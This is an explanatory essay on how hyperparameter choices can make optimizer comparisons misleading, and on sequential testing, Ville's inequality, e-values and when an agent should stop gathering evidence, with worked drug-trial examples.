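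Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, show that the choice of this set can determine which optimizer appears better. They repeated a well-known experiment by Ashia Wilson and others on VGG16, an image-recognition network. The experiment compared Adam, an adaptive optimizer that scales the adjustment of each parameter separately, with the non-adaptive optimizers SGD and Heavy Ball. Adam did worse when they varied the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. When they also varied one of those settings, epsilon, all the optimizers did about equally well. They expected this, because Adam behaves almost exactly like Heavy Ball when epsilon is large.

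In a second experiment, the ranking reversed. Cooper and colleagues trained a language model with Heavy Ball and with Nesterov, another non-adaptive optimizer, running each optimizer ten times with each grid of learning rates. Nesterov came out ahead when the grid was 1, 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40, but Heavy Ball came out ahead when it was only 10, 20, 30 and 40.

The first search is more informative about how well each optimizer can perform, because its grid contains the second. The two conclusions about Adam are also compatible when stated precisely: it does worse with the default epsilon and about equally well with a tuned one. They contradict each other only as claims about adaptive optimizers in general. Cooper and colleagues note that narrower claims could help avoid this problem. An agent that stores only "Adam is worse" and "Adam is not worse" loses the epsilon settings that would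 reconcile them.

### A logic of deception

Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon that tries to deceive researchers. It can run searches with any permitted settings and erase the records it doesn't like, but it can't control the random numbers. The demon represents the worst that could happen, whether by accident or by design.

Their logic has two operators. The formula ◇ₜA means that the demon has a strategy that is certain to make A true and takes an expected time of at most t. B(A) means that the researchers conclude A from the records they receive. They believe all logical truths, draw the consequences of their beliefs and never believe both A and not-A, but they may have no opinion about A. A way of drawing conclusions is non-deceptive for the time budget t if, for every A,

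not-(◇ₜB(A) and ◇ₜB(not-A)).

The demon must not be able to produce either conclusion at will. The VGG16 comparison violates this condition, because one search led to the conclusion that non-adaptive optimizers perform better and another led to the conclusion that they do not.

Any naive way of drawing conclusions, B₀, has a sceptical counterpart B*, defined by

B*(A) ↔ (B₀(A) and not-◇ₜB₀(not-A)).

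The sceptic accepts A only if the naive reasoner accepts A and the demon could not have led the naive reasoner to accept not-A within time t. To prove that the sceptic is safe, suppose the demon could deceive the sceptic, so that ◇ₜB*(A) and ◇ₜB*(not-A) are both true.

- By the definition of B*, ◇ₜB*(A) implies ◇ₜnot-◇ₜB₀(not-A).
- An axiom that Cooper and colleagues call symmetry reduces this to not-◇ₜB₀(not-A).
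- By the definition again, ◇ₜB*(not-A) implies ◇ₜB₀(not-A), which is a contradiction.

The proof depends on the symmetry axiom, by which if the demon could reach a point at which it cannot produce a result within time t, then it cannot produce that result now. This holds if the demon starts without any records, since it can always erase what it has and begin again. But it can fail if the demon already has records that would take longer than t to reproduce. Suppose it starts with two lucky records, one favouring A and the other not-A. It can erase either one and show the sceptic the other, and the sceptic will accept the conclusion because producing a contrary record would take too long. The sceptic is therefore safe from a demon that starts without records, but not from one that can select from old results, as researchers with unpublished studies sometimes can.

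### The defended search

Since B* is often impractical to compute, Cooper and colleagues propose a version for random search, in which the researchers draw hyperparameters at random from a distribution they have chosen. The sceptic divides the runs into R groups of K runs and accepts a conclusion only if all the groups support it. Suppose that changing the distribution can multiply the probability of any set of hyperparameters by at most e^γ. The search is then non-deceptive if

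R ≥ √(t · e^(γK) / K),

with time measured in runs. For K = 10 and γ = 0.1, a defence against a demon with 10,000 runs needs 53 groups, or 530 runs. The honest researcher therefore needs far less computing time than the demon. This advantage disappears when the permitted distributions differ more. With γ = 1, the researcher needs almost 47,000 runs.

In their experiment, Cooper and colleagues ran each optimizer 200 times and relaxed the rule. They drew 10,000 samples of 11 records and noted which conclusion most records in each sample supported. The sceptic accepted a conclusion if it had majority support in a large enough share of the samples. Let A be "the non-adaptive optimizer performs better than Adam".

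| Comparison | Share for A | Share for not-A | Needs 0.75 | Needs 0.8 | Needs 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD and Adam | 0.213 | 0.788 | not-A | nothing | nothing |
| Heavy Ball and Adam | 0.168 | 0.832 | not-A | not-A | nothing |

The 0.788 is the share of samples in which the majority favours not-A, not the probability that not-A is true, and it depends on the sample size. If each record gives one comparison and 62% of the comparisons favour not-A, the majority favours not-A in about 79% of samples of 11 and more than 99% of samples of 101. With samples of 101, the sceptic would accept not-A even at a threshold of 0.9, without any new runs. Requiring a larger share therefore makes the sceptic more cautious only if the sample size is fixed. The theorem does not cover this version either, because the theorem requires all the groups to agree.

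### Modal logic or statistics?

Cooper and colleagues chose modal logic because they think statistics cannot handle all the uncertainty. Researchers do not draw their search settings from a known distribution, and it is unclear what distribution to assign. Cooper and colleagues add that their contradictory results looked convincing by the usual statistical standards. A significance test shows whether a difference is likely to be due to chance in the search the researchers ran, not whether another search would have produced the same difference.

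This is a good argument against relying on significance tests, but a weaker one against probabilities in general. A degree of belief does not require a random process. The doctor can judge how probable it is that the earlier trial was sound, although nobody drew its quality from a distribution. A reader can also judge how probable a reported advantage would be if the favoured optimizer were no better and its supporters had tuned it more carefully. If they probably did tune it more carefully, the Bayes factor is close to 1. The reader may have no exact number, but a rough range is often enough to tell that a result should not change their opinion much.

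The demon avoids the need for such judgement by considering every permitted search, but someone must still decide which searches to permit. If the permitted settings include very bad ones for each optimizer, the demon can make either optimizer look worse, and a sceptic who takes that seriously can conclude nothing about which is better. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as reasonable depends on what researchers in the field accept, and they advise people to state how they chose their settings. Their practical defence also reintroduces numbers, through the bound γ and the shares in the table. The logic is more useful for exposing a conclusion that depends on an arbitrary choice than for deciding how much to believe when ten reasonable searches agree and one does not.

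### Later comparisons

More recent studies of optimizers have tried to remove the arbitrary choice. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten optimizers on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Earlier work had reported that various alternatives trained 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam. Wen and colleagues attribute much of this reported speedup to unequal tuning and misleading evaluations, and note that the best settings for one optimizer may be poor for another. With careful tuning, optimizers that process whole matrices of parameters were still faster than AdamW, by a factor of 1.4 for the smallest models and 1.1 for the largest. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also tuned its optimizers separately for different model sizes, from 124 million to 720 million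 parameters.

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), which reports results from the AlgoPerf benchmark, describes a growing body of comparisons in which matrix-based optimizers do better than methods that treat each parameter separately. One of these found that Muon, a matrix-based optimizer, was the most consistent top performer, and that averaging a model's parameters over the course of training gave a strong baseline that beat ordinary AdamW. In one part of AlgoPerf, each optimizer must use one fixed set of hyperparameters for nine training tasks, so nobody can get a better ranking by choosing a new hyperparameter grid for each task.

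The studies by Wen and colleagues and Cooper and colleagues agree more than a count of "better" and "not better" verdicts would suggest. An optimizer can be 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on a small model and 1.1 times as fast on a larger one, and it can lose its lead when someone tunes its rival properly. Readers who keep track of model size and tuning can often accept all the published rankings, whereas they would have to reject some if they treated each ranking as a verdict on the same general claim.

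## When an agent should stop gathering evidence

In their search experiments, Cooper and colleagues chose the number of runs beforehand and decided at the end what to believe. In an appendix they suggest another procedure, in which the researcher updates a belief after each result and stops once its strength meets a threshold. They name dynamic doxastic logic and numerical degrees of acceptance as possible tools but do not develop the idea.

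A researcher who keeps gathering evidence until it looks good enough may be bound to find what she hopes for, depending on how she measures the evidence.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a procedure of this kind, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. It compares two hypotheses, here p and not-p, each of which gives every possible result a definite probability. After each result, the researcher multiplies together the Bayes factors of all the results so far. If the product is Λ, and the researcher has chosen an upper limit A above 1 and a lower limit B below 1, she

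- accepts p as soon as Λ is at least A,
- accepts not-p as soon as Λ is at most B,
- and otherwise gathers another result.

An agent that stops when its probability for p reaches a threshold is carrying out Wald's test, because its new odds are its prior odds multiplied by Λ. To stop at a probability of U, it needs

A = (U / (1 − U)) / prior odds,

and the same formula gives B for the lower threshold. With a prior of 0.20 and thresholds of 0.95 and 0.05, A is 19/(1/4) = 76 and B is (1/19)/(1/4), or about 0.21. With a prior of 0.50, the limits would be 19 and 1/19.

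Wald set the limits from the error rates the researcher will tolerate, without using a prior. Let α be the chance of accepting p when it is false, and β the chance of accepting not-p when p is true. Every sequence of results that ends at the upper limit is at least A times as probable if p is true as if it is false. Summing the probabilities of these sequences gives 1 − β ≥ A · α, and the same reasoning at the lower limit gives β ≤ B · (1 − α). Wald therefore recommended A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α), ignoring the amount by which Λ overshoots a limit.

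### A worked case

Suppose the agent in the drug example again receives weak, independent trials that each give the right verdict with probability 0.6, so every result multiplies or divides the odds of p by 1.5. The agent starts with a degree of belief of 0.20 in p and stops when it reaches 0.95 or 0.05. To reach 0.95, the agent needs the odds to rise by a factor of 76, which takes a net 11 favourable results, since 1.5¹⁰ is about 58 and 1.5¹¹ about 86.5. A net 4 unfavourable results are enough to reach 0.05, because the odds need to fall by a factor of 4.75 and 1.5⁴ is about 5.06.

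Let u be the chance of reaching the upper limit first if p is true, and v the chance if p is false. A sequence that ends at the upper limit contains some number k of unfavourable results and k + 11 favourable ones. Whatever k is, the sequence is 1.5¹¹ times as probable if p is true, so

u = 86.5 · v.

Sequences that end at the lower limit are 1.5⁴ times less probable if p is true, so

1 − u = (1 − v) / 5.06.

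The second equation assumes that the agent eventually reaches one of the limits. It does so with probability 1, because 15 favourable results in a row would always be enough, and such a run is certain to occur at some point. Solving the two equations gives v = 0.0093 and u = 0.804.

Another theorem of Wald's gives the average number of results the agent gets before stopping. If p is true, each result raises the net count by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. By the theorem, the average final count is 0.2 times the average number of results, even though the results determine when the agent stops. The final count is 11 with probability 0.804 and −4 with probability 0.196, so its average is 8.06 and the average number of results is 8.06/0.2, or about 40. If p is false, the average final count is −3.86 and the average number of results is about 19.

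| | If the drug works | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping at 0.95 | 0.804 | 0.009 |
| Chance of stopping at 0.05 | 0.196 | 0.991 |
| Average number of results | 40 | 19 |

A test that fixes the number of results in advance would need about 60 to achieve the same two error rates. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates this low needs fewer results on average than the sequential test, whichever hypothesis is true.

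The agent dismisses almost one in five drugs that work. This is consistent with a threshold of 0.05, because the threshold limits the proportion of dismissed drugs that work. If 20% of the drugs tested work, as the prior implies, the agent dismisses about 83% of them, and only 4.7% of those dismissed work. A regulator who cares mainly about losing effective drugs should set β directly, as Wald did, or choose a lower threshold for rejection.

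An agent that settles many questions this way will get some of them wrong. After settling 20 independent questions at exactly 0.95, it should expect one mistake. As in the lottery paradox, it cannot also treat the conjunction of its conclusions as settled.

### Repeated looks at a significance test

A conventional significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect. The researcher calculates a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as hers if the null hypothesis is true, and rejects the hypothesis if the p-value is below 0.05. This keeps the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis at 5%, provided she tests once, after a number of observations she chose beforehand.

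If she tests after each of five equal batches of data and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. With ten batches it is about 19%. Each test can produce a false alarm, and later data cannot reverse a rejection. With no limit on the number of tests, a false alarm is certain, because the deviation she needs for significance grows in proportion to the square root of the number of observations, and the random drift of the total repeatedly exceeds any fixed multiple of that square root.

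*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) describes the same problem for a machine learning system that makes predictions continuously. Whoever monitors the system has no natural point to run a single test, so ordinary p-values and confidence intervals lose their guarantees.

### Ville's inequality

By contrast, if the drug does not work, the Bayes factor for p is 1 on average after any number of results. Each result multiplies it by 1.5 with probability 0.4 and by 2/3 with probability 0.6, so the average multiplier is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1. In most series, however, the factor shrinks towards 0.

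If the agent stops as soon as the factor reaches some number k, or after N results if it has not done so by then, the average factor when it stops is still 1. The series that reached k contribute at least k times their probability to this average, and the others contribute at least 0. The probability of reaching k within N results is therefore at most 1/k. Since this is true for every N, the probability of ever reaching k is also at most 1/k, however often the agent looks. Jean Ville proved this inequality in 1939.

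With k = 76, the bound is 0.0132, and the true chance in the worked case is 0.0093. de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, account for such gaps exactly. They prove that

1 = k · P(reaching k) + V + D + R.

V is the average overshoot, the amount by which the factor exceeds k when it reaches k, counted as 0 when it never does. D is the expected loss in games whose average multiplier is below 1, so here it is 0. R is the average factor left over in the series that never reach k. In the worked case the terms are 0.707, 0.098, 0 and 0.196. R is also the chance that the agent dismisses a drug that works. De la Peña and colleagues show that when the process is a Bayes factor, R always equals the chance of missing a true alternative.

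The gap means that a researcher who stops at 20 to keep false alarms below 5% is stricter than she needs to be. In one of their examples, the null hypothesis is a fair coin and the alternative is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. With a limit of 20 and at most 150 tosses, the probability of a false alarm is only 0.03, and the probability of detecting the biased coin is 0.64. Lowering the limit to about 13.2 raises the probability of a false alarm to 5% and the probability of detection to 0.71. But she must then stop at 150 tosses, because the lower limit doesn't guarantee that false alarms stay within 5% if she continues.

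### Whether the stopping rule matters

Suppose the agent stops at the upper limit after 39 results, of which 25 favoured p and 14 did not. The Bayes factor is 1.5¹¹, as it would be if the agent had planned on exactly 39 results. The decision to stop depended only on results the agent already had, so it adds no information about the drug. The p-value does depend on the plan. With a fixed 39 results, a useless drug would do at least this well with probability 0.002, while under the sequential plan the agent would accept a useless drug with probability 0.009.

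The statisticians Dennis Lindley and Leonard Savage concluded that stopping rules are irrelevant to what one should believe. This holds only if the reason for stopping is uninformative. If a company ends a trial early because of deaths it has not reported, the early ending is also evidence.

Opponents replied that an agent indifferent to stopping rules could reason to a foregone conclusion by deciding in advance what to believe and gathering data until its probability was high enough. For an agent with an ordinary prior, this plan can fail. The agent expects its future probability for p to equal, on average, its present one. The argument for Ville's inequality then shows that an agent at 0.20 gives itself a chance of at most 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, of ever reaching 0.95. Nearly all of this chance comes from cases in which the drug works. An onlooker who knows that the drug is useless would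 give the agent a chance of about 0.012, even if it dropped the lower limit and gathered data forever.

This protection depends on the prior. An agent that starts at 0.90 needs a net of only two favourable results to reach 0.95, and if the drug is useless, the agent still has a 4/9 chance of getting them. This is because the agent was nearly convinced before it began, not because the stopping rule is flawed, but a reader of its report should ask for the Bayes factor as well as the final probability.

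The protection can disappear with an improper prior, whose total weight is infinite. Suppose a researcher estimates the mean of normally distributed data and gives intervals of equal length the same weight. Her probability that the mean is positive is then 1 minus the one-sided p-value. Even if the true mean is 0, this probability is certain to reach 0.975 at some point if she keeps sampling, and she can stop when it does.

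de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, argue that difficulties also arise with the proper priors that researchers use by default. They were replying to the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, who had simulated 40,000 experiments that each stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations. Among experiments that reported odds of, say, 3.5 to 1, the favoured hypothesis was true about 3.5 times as often as its rival, just as in experiments of a fixed size.

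In Rouder's simulations, however, the size of the true effect came from the same prior that the analysis used. de Heide and Grünwald repeated the simulations with a popular default prior and a fixed effect, in which a fertiliser raises the average height of wheat from 1 metre to 1.3. The reported odds were somewhat off with a fixed sample size and much further off with optional stopping, where experiments that stopped early overstated the odds on average.

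The default prior they used is also hard to accept as anyone's opinion. Applied to maize, it implies more than one chance in twenty that a new fertiliser adds at least six metres to the average height. Other default priors depend on the experiment's design, so a researcher who planned 40 pots but checks the results after 23 does not know which prior to use. They asked colleagues who use one such prior for coins whether they would accept a bet that the prior makes favourable, and most said no.

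They accept that optional stopping does no harm to someone who really believes her prior, though it makes even her conclusions more sensitive to that prior. Their criticism therefore does not refute Lindley and Savage's argument, but it limits who can use it. The drug example has no prior over effect sizes, but it assumes chances of exactly 0.6 and 0.4. If the true chances are 0.55 and 0.45, the agent accepts 58% of the drugs that work and 6% of those that do not. Only 69% of the drugs it accepts at a stated probability of 0.96 actually work. Fixing the number of trials in advance would not correct this, because the mistake is in the Bayes factor.

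### E-values

Ville's inequality needs only an average of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so statisticians have defined a more general measure of evidence, the e-value, as any quantity that is never negative and meets that condition. The simplest example, according to *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026), is the ratio of the probabilities that two definite hypotheses give to a result. A researcher can multiply successive e-values if each has an average of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, given everything observed before it. She can then stop and reject the null hypothesis whenever the product exceeds 1/α, and her chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis is at most α. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

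*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, describes an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. In the drug example, the bettor starts with one unit and stakes everything they have on each trial, which returns 1.5 times the stake after a favourable result and two thirds of it after an unfavourable one. A bettor who ends up with 76 units was either very lucky or playing a game that was not fair.

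Many null hypotheses allow a range of chances, such as the hypothesis that a trial favours the drug with some probability θ of at most 0.4. The average return per unit is 1.5θ + (2/3)(1 − θ), which never exceeds 1 in this range, so the bet is still valid. If θ can be as high as 0.45, the average return can reach 1.04 and the guarantee is lost. An ordinary Bayes factor instead spreads a prior over the range, so its average may stay at 1 only for the mixture as a whole. De Heide and Grünwald explain that Bayes factors against a single fixed hypothesis always have Ville's guarantee, but against a range of hypotheses they have it only in special cases.

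The condition on each new e-value is easy to violate. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) considers forecasts made several periods ahead, where the forecaster issues the next forecast before learning the outcome of the last one. Multiplying all the e-values together then no longer gives an anytime-valid test. One solution is to divide the forecasts into several interleaved series and follow each separately. Medical trials have a similar problem when patients join before the outcomes of earlier patients are known.

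An e-value also doesn't measure how probable a hypothesis is. If an agent's initial probability for p is 0.20, a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of p raises it only to 0.83. A valid test can even be useless, since a bettor who never stakes anything always has exactly one unit and never raises a false alarm. E-values suit a reader who wants protection from false alarms without accepting the researcher's prior, but an agent that has to decide what to believe about the drug still needs a prior.

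These guarantees also don't protect readers from Cooper and colleagues' demon, which can erase its records and start again. If the drug is useless, each attempt has a probability of 0.0093 of reaching a 0.95 degree of belief that it works, and takes 19 results on average. The demon can therefore expect to need about 2,080 results to produce a convincing report, and it publishes only the last attempt. If the drug works, the demon can expect to need only about 210 results to produce a convincing report that it doesn't. A belief threshold keeps an honest researcher from fooling herself, but her readers also need to know that she has reported every result.

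### When more evidence is worth its cost

A fixed threshold does not depend on how the agent will use the belief. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected value should never refuse free evidence. For each possible result, the agent can choose the action that is best in light of it, and by its own updated probabilities that action is at least as good as the one it would have chosen without looking. Looking first is therefore at least as good, on average over the possible results, as acting at once, and it is strictly better if some result would lead the agent to a better action. The proof assumes that the agent will update by conditioning and that looking takes no time, money or other resources.

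When evidence has a cost, the agent should continue only while the expected improvement in its decision exceeds the cost. Suppose again that prescribing the drug is worth 5 if it works and −5 if it does not, and that not prescribing is worth 0. At 0.20 the doctor should not prescribe, and it takes a net four favourable results to push the probability above one half. The next result is therefore worth nothing by itself. But a doctor who considered only one result at a time would stop immediately, although a longer series can be well worth having:

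| Thresholds | Gain from better decisions | Average number of results | Net gain at 0.01 per result | Net gain at 0.03 per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.77 | 23.5 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.5 | 0.39 | 0.16 |

The stricter thresholds are better than the looser ones only when each result costs little. At 0.04 per result, the stricter pair costs more than it gains.

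The stakes also matter, so two doctors with the same evidence and the same probability can have good reason to stop at different times. Suppose the doctor has reached 0.956. If prescribing is worth 5 when it helps and −5 when it is in vain, another result has no immediate use, because it would take a net eight unfavourable results to change her decision to prescribe. If the drug is dangerous and prescribing it in vain is worth −100, she should prescribe only above 0.952. A single unfavourable result would lower her probability to 0.935 and should change her decision. One more result is now worth 0.74 to her, about twice the expected value of prescribing at once.

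A fixed threshold is still useful when the agent doesn't know who will act on its conclusion. A laboratory that publishes a result cannot work out what is at stake for every later reader. It can adopt a conventional threshold, report the Bayes factor, and leave readers to decide whether they need more evidence.

### Believing an answer and closing the question

Philosophers have often linked the end of inquiry to belief. Charles Sanders Peirce held in 1877 that inquiry starts with doubt and ends with settled opinion. More recently, Jane Friedman has argued that one should not inquire into a question while believing an answer to it. Together with a threshold view of belief, this leads to the rule Cooper and colleagues suggest, that an agent should gather evidence until the probability of some answer reaches the threshold and then stop.

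Double-checking is the obvious counterexample. A pharmacist who believes she has taken the right bottle may read the label again, because this takes two seconds and a mistake could kill someone. Friedman's defenders can say that she reopens the question and suspends judgement while she reads. But she would probably still bet that it is the right bottle and tell a colleague so, so it is more natural to say that she checks while still believing she has the right one.

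Christoph Kelp and others take knowledge to be the goal of inquiry. That standard can be far more demanding than any probability threshold. Someone who holds one ticket in a fair million-ticket lottery can be almost certain that it will lose, yet many philosophers deny that she knows this before the draw. If they are right, a long series of noisy trials might never settle whether the drug works, however high the probability rises. This seems too strict as a rule for stopping, because the doctor has to treat patients in the meantime.

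The expected value of more evidence is a better guide to what to do next than either belief or knowledge. It also explains why belief so often ends inquiry, since more evidence rarely changes what a confident agent does. But an agent can also stop without believing any answer because more evidence is too expensive. For example, a doctor might stop at a credence of 0.40 because they can't afford further trials.

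### Stopping rules in dynamic doxastic logic

A plain plausibility order gives the agent no threshold to wait for. At the start of the drug example, the doctor already believes not-p, so under the rule "stop when you believe p or believe not-p" she gathers no evidence. If she stops only when she believes p, she stops after the first favourable trial under either a lexicographic or a conservative upgrade.

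An agent cannot decide when to stop by waiting for a safe belief, one that no true information about the facts could overturn. Whatever the doctor believes is true in all the most plausible worlds, and no other world is at least as plausible as these. An agent that believes p therefore also believes that its belief in p is safe, so it cannot use safety to distinguish a belief based on one trial from one based on fifty.

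Graded belief solves this problem. Suppose each trial shifts the ranks by one, and the doctor stops when she believes either p or not-p with a firmness of at least 6 (Bel⁵ in Aucher's notation). Since p starts at rank 2, she needs a net eight results for p or a net four against it. She cannot work out from the ranks alone how often this rule will mislead her. If the chance of a favorable result is 0.6 when the drug works and 0.4 when it doesn't, she has a 0.81 probability of accepting a drug that works and a 0.03 probability of accepting one that doesn't.

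Aucher's own update would not work here, because it sets the firmness of p to a fixed value instead of shifting it. If every favourable trial sets the firmness to 1, further favourable trials never raise it above 1, so the agent never stops gathering evidence.

The stopping rule can be written as a small program that keeps getting results as long as the agent believes neither answer firmly enough. Loops of this kind make the logic of hard announcements undecidable. Van Benthem credits this finding to 2005 work by Joseph Miller and Lawrence Moss.

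A fixed sequence of announcements causes no such difficulty. Two announcements in a row have the same effect as one more complicated announcement:

[!A][!B]C ↔ [!(A and [!A]B)]C.

One can therefore combine any fixed number of announcements into a single announcement and then eliminate it with the reduction axioms. A loop has no fixed number of steps, so this method would need a separate formula for every possible number of repetitions.

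If A is a plain fact, announcing it again changes nothing, because the first announcement has already deleted every world where A is false. Repetition matters for sentences about what agents know. In a well-known puzzle, three children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father tells them that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows if their own forehead is muddy. Each round in which nobody knows rules out more worlds, and after two such rounds all three children know they are muddy.

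One can still follow a stopping rule, or analyse a particular one as in the worked case, despite undecidability. If the doctor also sets a maximum of, say, 100 trials, one can write the loop out as a finite series of conditional steps, and undecidability is no longer a problem. Without a maximum, a purely qualitative logic cannot prove that she will ever stop, because favourable and unfavourable results might alternate forever and the logic cannot express that this has probability 0.
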